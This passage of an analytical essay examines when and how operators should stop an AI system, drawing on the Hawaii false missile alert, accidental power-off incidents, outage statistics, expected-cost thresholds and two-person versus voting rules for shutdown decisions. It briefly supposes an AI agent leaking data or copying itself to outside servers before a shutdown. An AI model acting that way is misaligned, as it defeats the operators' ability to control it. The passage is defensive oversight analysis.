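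The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so the commission had only the written statement and could not fully judge its credibility. It still accepted the statement in its final report, which said the employee "believed that the missile threat was real," according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

The software did little to prevent false alerts. Officers sent tests and live alerts from the same screen, using the same login and a single menu. Before sending either, the software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" without showing the alert's text again. A clearer question might stop an officer who has picked the live template by mistake, but not one who believes a missile is coming.

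The agency also ran drills far more often than other emergency agencies. KSL's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* reports that the agency had held six missile drills in the previous eight days, and that the FCC thought such frequent drills, combined with poor safeguards, had made a false alert more likely.

The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, although its director knew after two minutes that the alert was false. At 8:12 the agency sent a cancellation instructing broadcasters and phone networks to stop repeating the alert. This could not remove the message from phones that had received it, and it gave the public no notice that they were safe. The agency had never planned for a false alert, so it had no correction ready and no procedure for sending one. After the cancellation, staff spent 15 minutes on phone calls and social media before they met to discuss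 a formal correction, which took another 14 minutes to write and send.

After the incident, the agency decided to require two credentialed officers to sign in and validate every alert and test. It also required advance notice of drills to supervisors, prepared a correction template, and asked its software supplier to separate tests more clearly from live alerts. It suspended missile drills during its own investigation. The FCC's advice to other agencies was narrower. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that the final report would recommend requiring more than one credentialed person for high-impact alerts that affect much of the population. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations* reports that the commission also wanted future missile tests to leave out the words "This is not a drill."

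McGinnis testified that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because only one officer believed the attack was real. That is probably right, since the other officers had heard the same call and understood it correctly. A second officer is a good safeguard against one person's misunderstanding when both have heard the original message, but a less certain one when the second learns of the attack from the first. The rule would not have sped up the correction, and could slow a future one, because a correction is itself an alert that two officers must validate.

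An AI company that stages emergencies to keep its operators in practice takes a similar risk. It can reduce this risk by connecting the stop button to a copy of the system during the drill and by warning a supervisor who will be present. It must then make sure that staff reconnect the button to the real system, or the next real stop command will reach only the copy.

### Controls pressed by accident

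Many data centres have an emergency power-off button, which cuts the electricity to the whole room in a fire or when someone is at risk of electrocution. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* describes accidental use as historically a major cause of data-centre outages, usually because someone mistook the button for a door release. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017), an engineering talk, gives the same explanation. The American electrical code has allowed the control to be outside the computer room since 2011, according to the talk, but older buttons remain by the door.

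Someone probably cut the power to New York's rail control centre on 29 August 2021 by accidentally pressing the emergency power-off button. Donelan (2021), in *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, quoted the investigators' findings to a mailing list for network engineers. Equipment logs and the manufacturer's assessment suggested that someone had pressed the button by hand. The button had no protective cover, and still had none when the investigators inspected it.

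Safety covers help, but engineers also recall accidents involving covers and other precautions. Finch (2016), in *Don't press the big red buttom on the wall!*, quotes a colleague whose technician knocked a cover off with his backpack and then pressed the button while trying to put it back. At another site, staff responded to an accidental shutdown by fitting what they thought was a safety cover. It was a latch for holding the switch down, as they found when someone demonstrated how hard the button now was to press. Huff, replying to Donelan in *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, remembers an operator who stood between a group of schoolchildren and a mainframe to protect the machine, leaned back, and hit the button himself. These informal recollections don't show how often covers fail, but a company can learn from them to test a new cover with the switch disconnected.

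Requiring two people to press separate buttons would prevent nearly all such accidents, since two people would seldom press both by mistake at the same time. But for a power-off button, the rule could kill someone who is alone in a burning room and needs to cut the power. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* page instructs people in a university server room to call staff when someone is in danger, but to press any of the buttons at the exits if no staff are available. A cover, a clear label and an alarm that sounds when someone lifts the cover reduce accidents while still letting one person cut the power.

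Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff* reproduces a control from NIST, the US standards institute, that requires organisations to place the shutoff where authorised staff can reach it and to protect it from unauthorised use. The control does not specify how many people must operate the shutoff. In *Blackout and Weather-Driven EDS Incidents Underscore the Need for Stronger Operational Discipline* (2025), BSEE, the American offshore drilling regulator, advises companies both to guard essential controls against accidental activation and to train crews to act "quickly and confidently" when safety is at risk.

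An operator stopping an AI system through software can choose the wrong system from a list. To reduce this risk, the screen can show the system's name, the number of customers using it and whether the command is live or a test, and require the operator to type the name. This takes a few seconds. A second person adds protection only if she reads those details herself rather than approving whatever her colleague sends.

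### Sabotage, hoaxes and missed deadlines

On 15 April 2007, a disgruntled technician pressed the power-off button at the data centre that controls California's electrical grid. Miller (2007), in *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button*, reports that the FBI called it deliberate sabotage. Officials said that it could have disrupted power across the western United States if it had happened during business hours instead of late on a Sunday. A cover or confirmation screen would not stop someone who wants to cause an outage, but requiring a second person to authorise the shutdown would, unless the two were working together or the saboteur had stolen the other's login.

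A hoax works by giving an honest operator a reason to stop the system. Someone might phone at night, claim to be a government official and demand an immediate shutdown. In Hawaii, a supervisor pretending to be Pacific Command set off a state-wide alert without meaning to deceive the public. The operator's best protection is to hang up and call the official on a number the company already holds. A second person who hears of the order only from the operator is just as vulnerable to the hoax, so she should make that call herself.

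An attacker could also provoke an alert by making harmless activity look like a theft. Two people reading the same planted evidence may both be fooled. Limiting the shutdown to the suspicious account makes this attack less attractive, because the attacker then shuts down mainly their own session.

A missed deadline can stop a harmless system even if nobody believes it is dangerous. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, staff would have to pause an unusual job if the only engineer who could explain it was on a flight. The company accepts some false pauses in return for fewer long delays. A second engineer who can explain the job would prevent some false pauses, but requiring two people to agree that the alert is false would cause more. The right default depends on what is being stopped and whether it would be paused or fully shut down.

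### What interruptions have cost

Researchers have counted AI outages far more thoroughly than they have estimated their cost. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related computing services since January 2025. It includes disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between one and 24 hours. Anthropic had 303 of these, totalling 838 hours, an average of nearly three hours each. OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours, an average of about five hours each. A disruption may affect only some models or tools. Companies gave no cause in 95 per cent of their status reports, so the registry cannot show how many disruptions, if any, were false shutdowns. Unplanned outages are still a reasonable guide to what users lose when a service stops without notice.

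Reports from users suggest that disruptions have become more common. The internet-measurement company Ookla counted the days on which an AI service received more than ten times its median number of daily problem reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, there were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla compared each day with the service's median for the whole period, so a service that gained many users would exceed the threshold more easily towards the end, even if it had not become less reliable.

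Wu also measured what developers did during outages, by following programs that trade automatically on Ethereum, a public ledger that shows when a developer releases a new program and what it trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell by a third, though the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 8 to 51 per cent. Releases were down by a similar amount two days later and then seemed to recover, leaving about 15 per cent fewer over four days, so some of the work was delayed rather than lost.

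Most trading by existing programs continued at its usual rate because those programs do not need to consult a model before each trade. Traders seized collateral for bad loans less often during outages, and Wu could not establish why. The ledger does not record who uses AI tools, so the link to the outages is indirect, and cryptocurrency traders are an unusual group. Still, the contrast suggests that the harm from a shutdown depends on whether the work needs the model at each step. A company that uses a model to write software loses some working time, while one whose product calls the model for every customer stops serving customers.

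Italy's data-protection authority caused a longer interruption in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an early study that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian developers' work, although they closed noticeably fewer issues (recorded bugs and tasks). Less experienced developers seemed to do better without ChatGPT. The study covered a short period soon after ChatGPT's release, when fewer people had built their work around it, and other AI tools remained available during the ban. A shutdown of a widely used model in 2026 would probably disrupt more work.

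Shutting down one system can also disrupt services at other companies. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages that lasted two to three hours. SpaceX blamed a failure at its Memphis data centre for the disruption to xAI's Grok, and apologised to other companies that use its computers. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, and some observers suggested that users of Claude and Grok had overwhelmed ChatGPT when they switched to it. OpenAI instead blamed a routing error. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* reports that the coding tool Cursor also failed, because it depends on models from several of these companies. An operator who shuts down a cluster may therefore also stop services she doesn't know about.

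None of this work estimates how much an outage costs. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 serious incidents, lists lost revenue, higher support costs and damage to reputation, but gives no amounts. Darren Guccione of the software company Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model, and so have more to lose if it goes offline.

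An abrupt stop also destroys unsaved work. Fermilab, the American physics laboratory, warns in its outage procedure that cutting the power can corrupt databases, and tells staff to call a database expert as soon as possible. Companies that train AI models limit the loss by saving the model's state at intervals. In a hypothetical training run, 10,000 chips cost \$2 an hour each and the company saves once an hour. A sudden stop would waste half an hour's work on average, or \$10,000. Leaving the chips idle for 12 hours while staff investigate would cost another \$240,000, so a quick restart would save far more money than backing up the model more often.

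The hardest effect of a false shutdown to estimate is how it changes the operator's next decision. Colleagues and customers notice a false shutdown at once and know who ordered it. If the operator leaves a system running and it turns out to be harmless, nobody thanks or blames her. After one embarrassing stop, she may want much stronger evidence before ordering another. McGinnis warned that a false warning could similarly reduce the public's trust in later ones. Nobody has measured either effect for AI operators, but both could outlast the outage.

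### When a stop is worth its cost

The earlier threshold for stopping assumed that a stop prevents all the harm. To drop that assumption, let *C* be the cost of a false shutdown (*F* in the earlier formula) and *L* the loss that a stop would prevent in a real emergency, after subtracting the disruption that the stop itself causes. *L* leaves out data that the agent has already leaked and transfers that will continue after the stop. With *p* again the probability that the emergency is real, stopping is better when *pL*, the expected loss it prevents, exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, the expected cost of a needless stop. That happens when

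*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a false shutdown costs \$1 million and a stop in a real emergency would prevent a loss of \$1 billion. Stopping then has the lower expected cost if the chance that the alert is real is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. An alert from the stricter monitor has a 1-in-520 chance of being real, so ignoring it has an expected cost of \$1.9 million, while stopping has an expected cost of just under \$1 million. An operator with no quick way to check should stop the system, even though she will be wrong 519 times in 520. An alert from the looser monitor, with a 1-in-40,000 chance of being real, does not justify a full shutdown, since ignoring it has an expected cost of only \$25,000.

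A narrower pause costs less but may also prevent less harm. In the table below, the operator can pause the one suspicious agent, pause every session that can reach outside systems, or shut down the whole service. The costs are again invented. The last column shows how much better each choice is, on average, than doing nothing about a 1-in-520 alert.

| Scope of the stop | Cost if false (*C*) | Loss prevented if real (*L*) | Threshold | Expected gain at 1 in 520 |
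|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | \$1,000 | \$100 million | about 1 in 100,000 | \$191,000 |
| All sessions with outside access | \$100,000 | \$900 million | about 1 in 9,000 | \$1.63 million |
| Whole service | \$1 million | \$1 billion | about 1 in 1,000 | \$925,000 |

All three stops pass their thresholds, which shows only that each is better than doing nothing. Pausing the sessions with outside access is the best of the three. The full shutdown becomes the best choice once the chance of an emergency exceeds about 0.9 per cent, because its extra \$100 million of protection is then worth the extra \$900,000 it costs. For the looser monitor's alerts, pausing the single agent is the only stop worth making.

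*L* is the weakest number in the calculation because nobody has good records of what a rare AI emergency costs. A guess of \$100 million would raise the threshold for a full shutdown tenfold, to about 1 per cent. But for a 1-in-520 alert and a \$1 million shutdown, the operator only has to decide whether the stop would prevent more than about \$519 million of harm. If *L* might include many deaths, almost any suspicion could justify a stop, and the decision depends on whose estimate she accepts. A company should settle that estimate before an alert arrives. The probability may be just as doubtful, since it comes from an assumed rate of one emergency a year.

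The formula also treats each alert as if it were the only one. The stricter monitor raises about one alert a day. Stopping the whole service every time would cost \$365 million a year and prevent an average of \$700 million in losses, so the formula favours stopping. But customers would leave a service that stopped every day, and once lost business raised the average cost of a stop above about \$1.9 million, the policy would cost more than it saved. If repeated false shutdowns also led operators to demand a 1 per cent chance of an emergency before stopping anything, they would ignore all of these alerts, including the real ones.

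Checking an alert before stopping the system is often cheaper if the harm grows slowly. Suppose a ten-minute check would show for certain whether the alert is real, and an emergency would do \$1 billion of damage evenly over ten hours. Waiting for the check would allow about \$17 million of damage in a real emergency. If the alert has a 1-in-520 chance of being real, the expected cost of waiting is about \$32,000, far less than the \$1 million cost of an immediate false shutdown. Stopping at once would be better only if more than about \$519 million of the damage occurred during those ten minutes. If the alert has an even chance of being real, that threshold falls to \$1 million. The \$17 million of damage exceeds it, so the operator should stop the system immediately.

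Harm from software may not grow at a steady rate. While an operator spends ten minutes checking an alert, an agent might copy itself to outside servers without doing any visible damage. By the time she confirmed the emergency, it would be too late for a shutdown to stop the copies. She can avoid that risk if she is able to cut the agent's outside access while she checks.

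## How a two-person rule changes false shutdowns and missed emergencies

Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must agree before an AI system is shut down. Under an either-person rule, either of them can order the shutdown alone, and under a two-of-three rule, any two of three people must agree. Requiring agreement prevents false shutdowns, but it can also cause more missed emergencies, because each person who must agree may wrongly refuse. The size of both effects depends on how well people judge alerts and whether they misjudge the same ones.

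### Error rates when people judge independently

Let *a* be the share of false alerts on which one person would wrongly order a stop, and *m* the share of real emergencies in which that person would fail to order one. Suppose people judge independently, so that one person's error on an alert does not help predict another's. The chance that two people are both wrong is then the product of their separate chances.

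Under the two-person rule, a false alert causes a shutdown only if both people are wrong, which has probability *a*². In a real emergency both must be right, so they miss it with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)². The either-person rule reverses the pattern, with a false shutdown rate of 1 − (1 − *a*)² and a miss rate of *m*². Under the two-of-three rule, at least two people must be wrong to cause a false shutdown, which has probability

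3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³.

The miss rate has the same form, with *m* in place of *a*.

Suppose each person would shut down the system on 5 per cent of false alerts and fail to shut it down in 10 per cent of real emergencies. The stricter monitor at the invented AI service raises one false alert a day.

| Rule | False alerts that cause a shutdown | False shutdowns a year | Real emergencies missed after an alert |
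|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 18 | 10% |
| Two-person | 0.25% | 1 | 19% |
| Either-person | 9.75% | 36 | 1% |
| Two-of-three | 0.725% | 3 | 2.8% |

The two-person rule prevents about 17 false shutdowns a year but nearly doubles the rate of missed emergencies. The two-of-three rule results in fewer false shutdowns and fewer missed emergencies than leaving the decision to one person, because no one person's mistake can determine the outcome.

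That benefit depends on each person being right more than half the time. The testers in Anthropic's experiment let through 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands. If three such testers had judged each command independently and two had to agree to block it, they would have let through about 95 per cent, because a tester who noticed the danger would usually have been outvoted. With two independent testers, either of whom could block a command, about 75 per cent would have got through, because both would have had to miss the danger (0.864 × 0.864).

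### Which rule costs least

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in organisations that accept or reject projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, in which any one of several units can accept it. A shutdown corresponds to an accepted project, which is good in a real emergency and bad after a false alert. A two-person rule therefore works like a two-level hierarchy, and an either-person rule works like a two-unit polyarchy.

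Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of any size. If each of *n* members votes to accept with probability *s*, the chance that at least *k* of them do so is

Σ (*n* choose *j*) *s*<sup>*j*</sup>(1 − *s*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup>, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*.

For any rule, setting *s* to *a* gives the false shutdown rate, and setting *s* to 1 − *m* gives the share of emergencies in which the group orders a stop.

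The best value of *k* also depends on what the two errors cost. With *p* the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of a false shutdown and *L* the loss that a stop would prevent, the ratio that matters is

β = (1 − *p*)*C* / *pL*.

At β = 1, stopping on every alert without checking it would break even. Sah and Stiglitz proved that a simple majority is the best rule when β = 1 and people make both kinds of error equally often. If β is below 1 and people wrongly accept less often than they wrongly reject, the best rule never requires more than a majority.

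With two people, the either-person rule has a lower expected cost than the two-person rule when β is below *m*(1 − *m*) / [*a*(1 − *a*)], which is about 1.9 here. For the stricter monitor, whose alerts are real 1 time in 520, this happens when *L* is more than about 275 times *C*. A single operator's error rates are exactly halfway between those of the other two rules, so her expected cost is too. It is therefore never the lowest of the three, unless all three are equal.

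The table below uses the earlier figure of \$1 million for a false shutdown. It assumes one real emergency a year, with a 70 per cent chance that the monitor catches it. It leaves out emergencies that never raise an alert.

| Rule | Yearly cost if a stop would prevent \$1 billion of harm | Yearly cost if a stop would prevent \$100 million |
|---|---|---|
| One person | \$88 million | \$25 million |
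| Two-person | \$134 million | \$14 million |
| Either-person | \$43 million | \$36 million |
| Two-of-three | \$22 million | \$5 million |

The two-person rule is the worst in one column of the table and second best in the other, so any claim that it is safer has to state the costs. The two-of-three rule is best in both columns, but the table omits staff time, the delay in reaching people, and any customers lost after repeated shutdowns.

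The rules differ widely in how much staff time they take. In a committee, every member examines every case, whereas in a hierarchy the higher level examines only what the lower level has approved. If the operator calls her colleague only when she wants to shut the system down, the colleague examines about 18 false alerts a year, which takes three hours at ten minutes each. Under an either-person rule, the colleague has to examine the alerts that the operator dismissed, including about 347 false ones, which take 58 hours. A two-of-three rule needs the third person only when the other two disagree, about 35 times a year.

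Sah (1991) compares fallible organisations to machines built from unreliable parts. A theorem about such machines shows that one can be completely reliable only if it has infinitely many parts, which an economist would consider infinitely expensive.

These calculations hold only if people apply the same standard under every rule, which they may not do and sometimes should not. An operator who knows that a colleague must also agree can reasonably vote for a stop on weaker evidence. If real and false alerts look like two bell curves of equal width, a person who wrongly stops on 5 per cent of false alerts and misses 10 per cent of emergencies could lower her standard until those rates were 10 and 5 per cent. Two people who both did this would cause shutdowns on 1 per cent of false alerts and miss 9.75 per cent of emergencies. That is far fewer false shutdowns and slightly fewer misses than one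 person using the original standard. A company could therefore tell staff working under a two-person rule to vote for a stop sooner than they would alone, but it would have to check that they did not just become careless.

### Voting in industrial safety systems

Engineers face this choice when they connect sensors to an automatic shutdown. Two international standards cover such arrangements, IEC 61508 for safety-related electronic systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries. Engineers describe the arrangements by how many channels must agree. In a "one out of two" (1oo2) system, either sensor can stop the plant. A 2oo2 system needs both, and a 2oo3 system needs any two of three. These match the either-person, two-person and two-of-three rules.

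Risknowlogy's *Redundancy in Functional Safety* explains redundancy with three men holding a ladder. Two of them are redundant if one man is enough to hold it, but none is redundant if it takes all three. By this measure, a two-person rule has no redundancy for stopping a system, because nobody can order the stop if either person is asleep or locked out of an account. The two-of-three rule still works when one person is unavailable, although the remaining two must then agree.

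Redundant parts often fail for the same reason. Primatech's *The Importance of Diversity for Redundant Safeguards* calls this common cause failure and says that redundancy reduces the chance of failure only to the extent that a plant avoids such failures. Engineers allow for them with a beta factor (a different quantity from the cost ratio above), which is the share of failures that affect both channels at once. A comment on a blog run by the chipmaker Analog Devices gives 10 per cent as an example of the highest value, for channels that do not test themselves. If two people each miss 10 per cent of emergencies, a beta factor of 10 per cent raises the chance that both miss the same emergency from 1 per cent to 1.8 per cent.

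People probably have far more of their mistakes in common than sensors do. Unlike sensors, people may check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too, and they can influence each other's judgement by conferring.

### When people make the same mistakes

Statisticians measure shared mistakes with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 for independent judgements and 1 for people who always agree. The chance that two people both wrongly stop on a false alert becomes

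*a*² + ρ*a*(1 − *a*).

A correlation of 0.5 has the same effect as if the two people shared one judgement on half of the alerts and judged the rest independently. The two-person rule's false shutdown rate is then about 2.6 per cent, the average of 5 and 0.25 per cent. Its miss rate is 14.5 per cent, the average of 10 and 19 per cent. A company that introduced the rule to cut false shutdowns from 18 a year to 1 would still have nearly 10.

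Correlation between the two people's decisions has the opposite effect on the either-person rule, raising its miss rate from 1 to 5.5 per cent and lowering its false shutdown rate from 9.75 to about 7.4 per cent. If the correlation is the same for false alerts and real emergencies, it does not change which of the two rules does less harm overall. It brings the results of both rules closer to those of asking one person.

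Nuclear engineers have used a similar calculation for decades. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* sets five levels of dependence between human errors. If *N* is a person's usual chance of erring, her chance of erring after a colleague has erred is *N* at zero dependence, (1 + 19*N*)/20 at low, (1 + 6*N*)/7 at moderate, (1 + *N*)/2 at high and 1 at complete dependence. For two equally skilled people, these formulas correspond to the correlations below, so a correlation of 0.5 matches the handbook's high dependence.

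| Dependence | Correlation | False shutdowns a year, two-person rule | Emergencies missed, two-person rule | Emergencies missed, either-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 19% | 1% |
| Low | 0.05 | 2 | 18.6% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 3 | 17.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 0.5 | 10 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 18 | 10% | 10% |

Analysts choose the level of dependence largely by judgement, yet moving from moderate to high nearly triples the number of false shutdowns. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, criticise the levels for not covering the range of dependence consistently. In *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) still describe dependence as a critical source of uncertainty, particularly when operators must take several actions in order under growing stress. Nobody has measured dependence for people deciding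 whether to stop an AI system.

Two people who share a screen can make the same mistake. If the monitor's list of company servers is out of date, both may read that an agent is sending passwords to an outsider when the server belongs to the company. The second person may notice if the operator misreads the screen, but has no way to know that the list is wrong. Two engineers with the same training can also misjudge accurate evidence in the same way, for example if both have learned to treat network scanning as a normal part of a hacking test.

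Under a two-person rule, one person may defer to the other instead of making a separate judgement. When the operator phones her manager and says, "This looks like theft, can I stop it?", the manager hears a conclusion before seeing any evidence. A manager who trusts the operator may just agree, particularly at three in the morning. Deference can also block a justified stop if a junior operator abandons a correct judgement because a senior colleague sounds unconcerned.

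Two people's errors remain somewhat correlated even if they never communicate, because certain harmless alerts look alarming to everyone. Suppose that one false alert in ten is of this kind, and that each person wrongly stops on 41 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the rest. Each person's overall error rate is still 5 per cent. But both would wrongly stop on 1.7 per cent of false alerts, nearly seven times the 0.25 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Separating the two people would not change this, though giving one of them better evidence could.

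### How far the monitor limits every rule

People can authorise a stop only if they know there may be an emergency. If the monitor detects 70 per cent of emergencies, even people who never made a mistake would respond to only 70 per cent. The share of emergencies that end in a stop is the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of alerted emergencies in which people order a stop.

| Rule | 70% monitor, independent judgements | 70% monitor, correlation 0.5 | 90% monitor, independent judgements |
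|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 63% | 63% | 81% |
| Two-person | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Either-person | 69% | 66% | 89% |
| Two-of-three | 68% | 66% | 87% |

The correlated figure for the two-of-three rule assumes that all three people share one judgement on half of the alerts. With the 70 per cent monitor, the choice of rule changes the share of emergencies stopped by at most 13 percentage points, while the monitor's own misses reduce it by 30. A two-person rule with the better monitor stops more emergencies than an either-person rule with the weaker one.

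If the company reaches 90 per cent by lowering the monitor's alert threshold, the comparison makes that monitor look better than it is. The monitor would raise 100 false alerts a day instead of 1, so there would be about 91 false shutdowns a year even under a two-person rule with independent judgements. People would be unlikely to judge 100 alerts a day as carefully as one, so both error rates could be higher than the table assumes.

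Operators might notice some emergencies that the monitor misses, but they are less likely to look for them once they have a monitor. In a flight simulation that Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students tracked a target, followed their position on a map and watched gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid still improved overall performance from about 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100, because it helped with the events it announced.

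### Evidence that two people are less than twice as good

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, using a similar simulation. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students all knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either figure. If the members of a pair had erred independently at those rates, and either could have corrected the other, the pair would have missed about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong instructions. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a benefit of that size, but might not have detected a small one.

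Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not help either. Teaching people about these two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after the standard training, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. This gives AI companies modest support for showing operators examples of convincing false alerts.

The pairs may have done badly partly because of how the task divided their work. One student pressed all the buttons while the other checked the display and solved multiplication problems. Professional pilots working in pairs made the same errors in a parallel simulation, but it did not test pilots working alone. The experiments also tested people watching a routine display, whereas a second authoriser at an AI company would be asked specifically to decide whether to stop a system.

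People may make less effort when someone else shares the job, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested for this by counting how often people checked an automated system in a simulated chemical plant. The 36 participants could verify each of 144 automated diagnoses by opening two readings. Some believed they alone were responsible, while others knew that a partner behind a partition was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

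People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked about 85 each. Together, two partners covered 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If each partner had worked as hard as the solo participants and chosen which diagnoses to check independently, a pair would have covered about 137. The automation never failed in this experiment, so the results measure effort rather than how many failures people caught.

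*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people who worked with a partner and expected only a team assessment found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. The pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people alone, and the pair did better. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the loss of effort.

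Adding still more people could reduce reliability. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15 per cent. At that rate, a crew of two or three does better than one person, but a larger crew eventually does worse. The 15 per cent is an assumption, so the calculation does not establish a maximum size for a shutdown committee.

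Hospitals offer evidence from real work, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The observers called a check independent if each nurse worked through it separately, and primed if one nurse shared information that could influence the other.

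The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check on 92.5 per cent of these and an independent check on 36, or 1 per cent. Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between the required checks and medication errors. The results were compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall in the odds of an error to a 21 per cent rise. The checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

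When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, however, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower. They may have concentrated harder on a check they thought worthwhile, or more careful nurses may have chosen to check more often. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well a separate second judgement works.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review of 13 hospital studies, found too little evidence that two nurses prevent more errors than one. Of the three studies it rated as good, one found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no link between double-checking and errors, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, in which the first nurse gives the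 second information that could influence the check.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively, though it agreed that the research was poor. Its position is reasonable, because a study of primed checks is weak evidence about independent ones. But this also means that the case for independent checks rests mostly on reasoning rather than measured results.

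Where studies have found a benefit, it can be small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison in which errors fell by 29 per cent with a second nurse, from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. An independent checker who caught nine errors in ten would have reduced them by 90 per cent.

People may check an incorrect step without noticing the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that staff had made before the double-check and could still have corrected, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but did not identify the error.

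A nurse checking a medicine dose can compare the label with the prescription, but an operator checking an AI alert often has no correct answer to compare with the agent's log. A second operator therefore has more chance to add a fact the first didn't know, but also more reason to accept the first operator's interpretation.

### Making the second check independent

The second person should start from different evidence from the operator's, such as the network team's record of who owns a server. A colleague who receives only the operator's summary is less likely to find a mistake than one who reads the log.

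Each person should record a verdict and a reason before learning what the other thinks. It would help to ask "What is this agent doing?" instead of "Do you agree that we should stop it?" They can then compare notes, which may produce a better decision than counting votes. Sah and Stiglitz assumed that members pass on only approval or disapproval because sharing everything they know would be impractical. Two people discussing one serious alert can share much more, provided neither starts by announcing the answer.

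Calling the second person only after the operator has decided to stop the system saves time but reveals her decision. If the company also sent the second person some alerts that the operator judged harmless, they could not infer from the call itself which answer she expected. At the invented service, one such alert for each genuine request would add only about three hours of work a year. In an urgent case, the company could send the alert to both people at once.

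Staff should know that the company will assess each person's judgement as well as the team's result. A record that shows only "two approvals received" gives each person a reason to rely on the other. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a documented check does not prove that both nurses thought about it. It also lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse as obstacles. If a rule ignores these pressures, the second person may sign without examining the case.

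Using software for the second judgement would not necessarily prevent social loafing. The Psychologist reports an experiment in which people inspected products for defects after a robot had done so. They seemed to look less attentively than people working alone, although they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. An AI company could hide the software's result until the operator had recorded her own judgement. The company should also avoid software that relies on the same log and model as the monitor.

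A company can use staged alerts to estimate the correlation between two people's errors. Suppose two people each judge 200 staged false alerts and wrongly shut down the system on 10. They should both be wrong on the same alert about 0.5 times on average if they judge independently, and about five times if the correlation is 0.5. Adding 100 staged emergencies would test whether they miss the same ones. The estimate would apply only if the staged alerts were as varied and difficult as real ones, and participants might try harder if they recognised a test.

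### The two-person check in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's two-person rule for certain systems that identify people by their biometric features. Under Article 14(5), an organisation using one of these systems may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. *Article 14* applies to these systems from 2 December 2027.

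The two-person rule, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. According to the recital, which the firm also reproduces, the rule exists because of the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The two people may come from the same organisation, and one may operate the system. The phrase "separately verified" suggests independence, but neither passage requires them to use different evidence or to hide their first judgements from each other.

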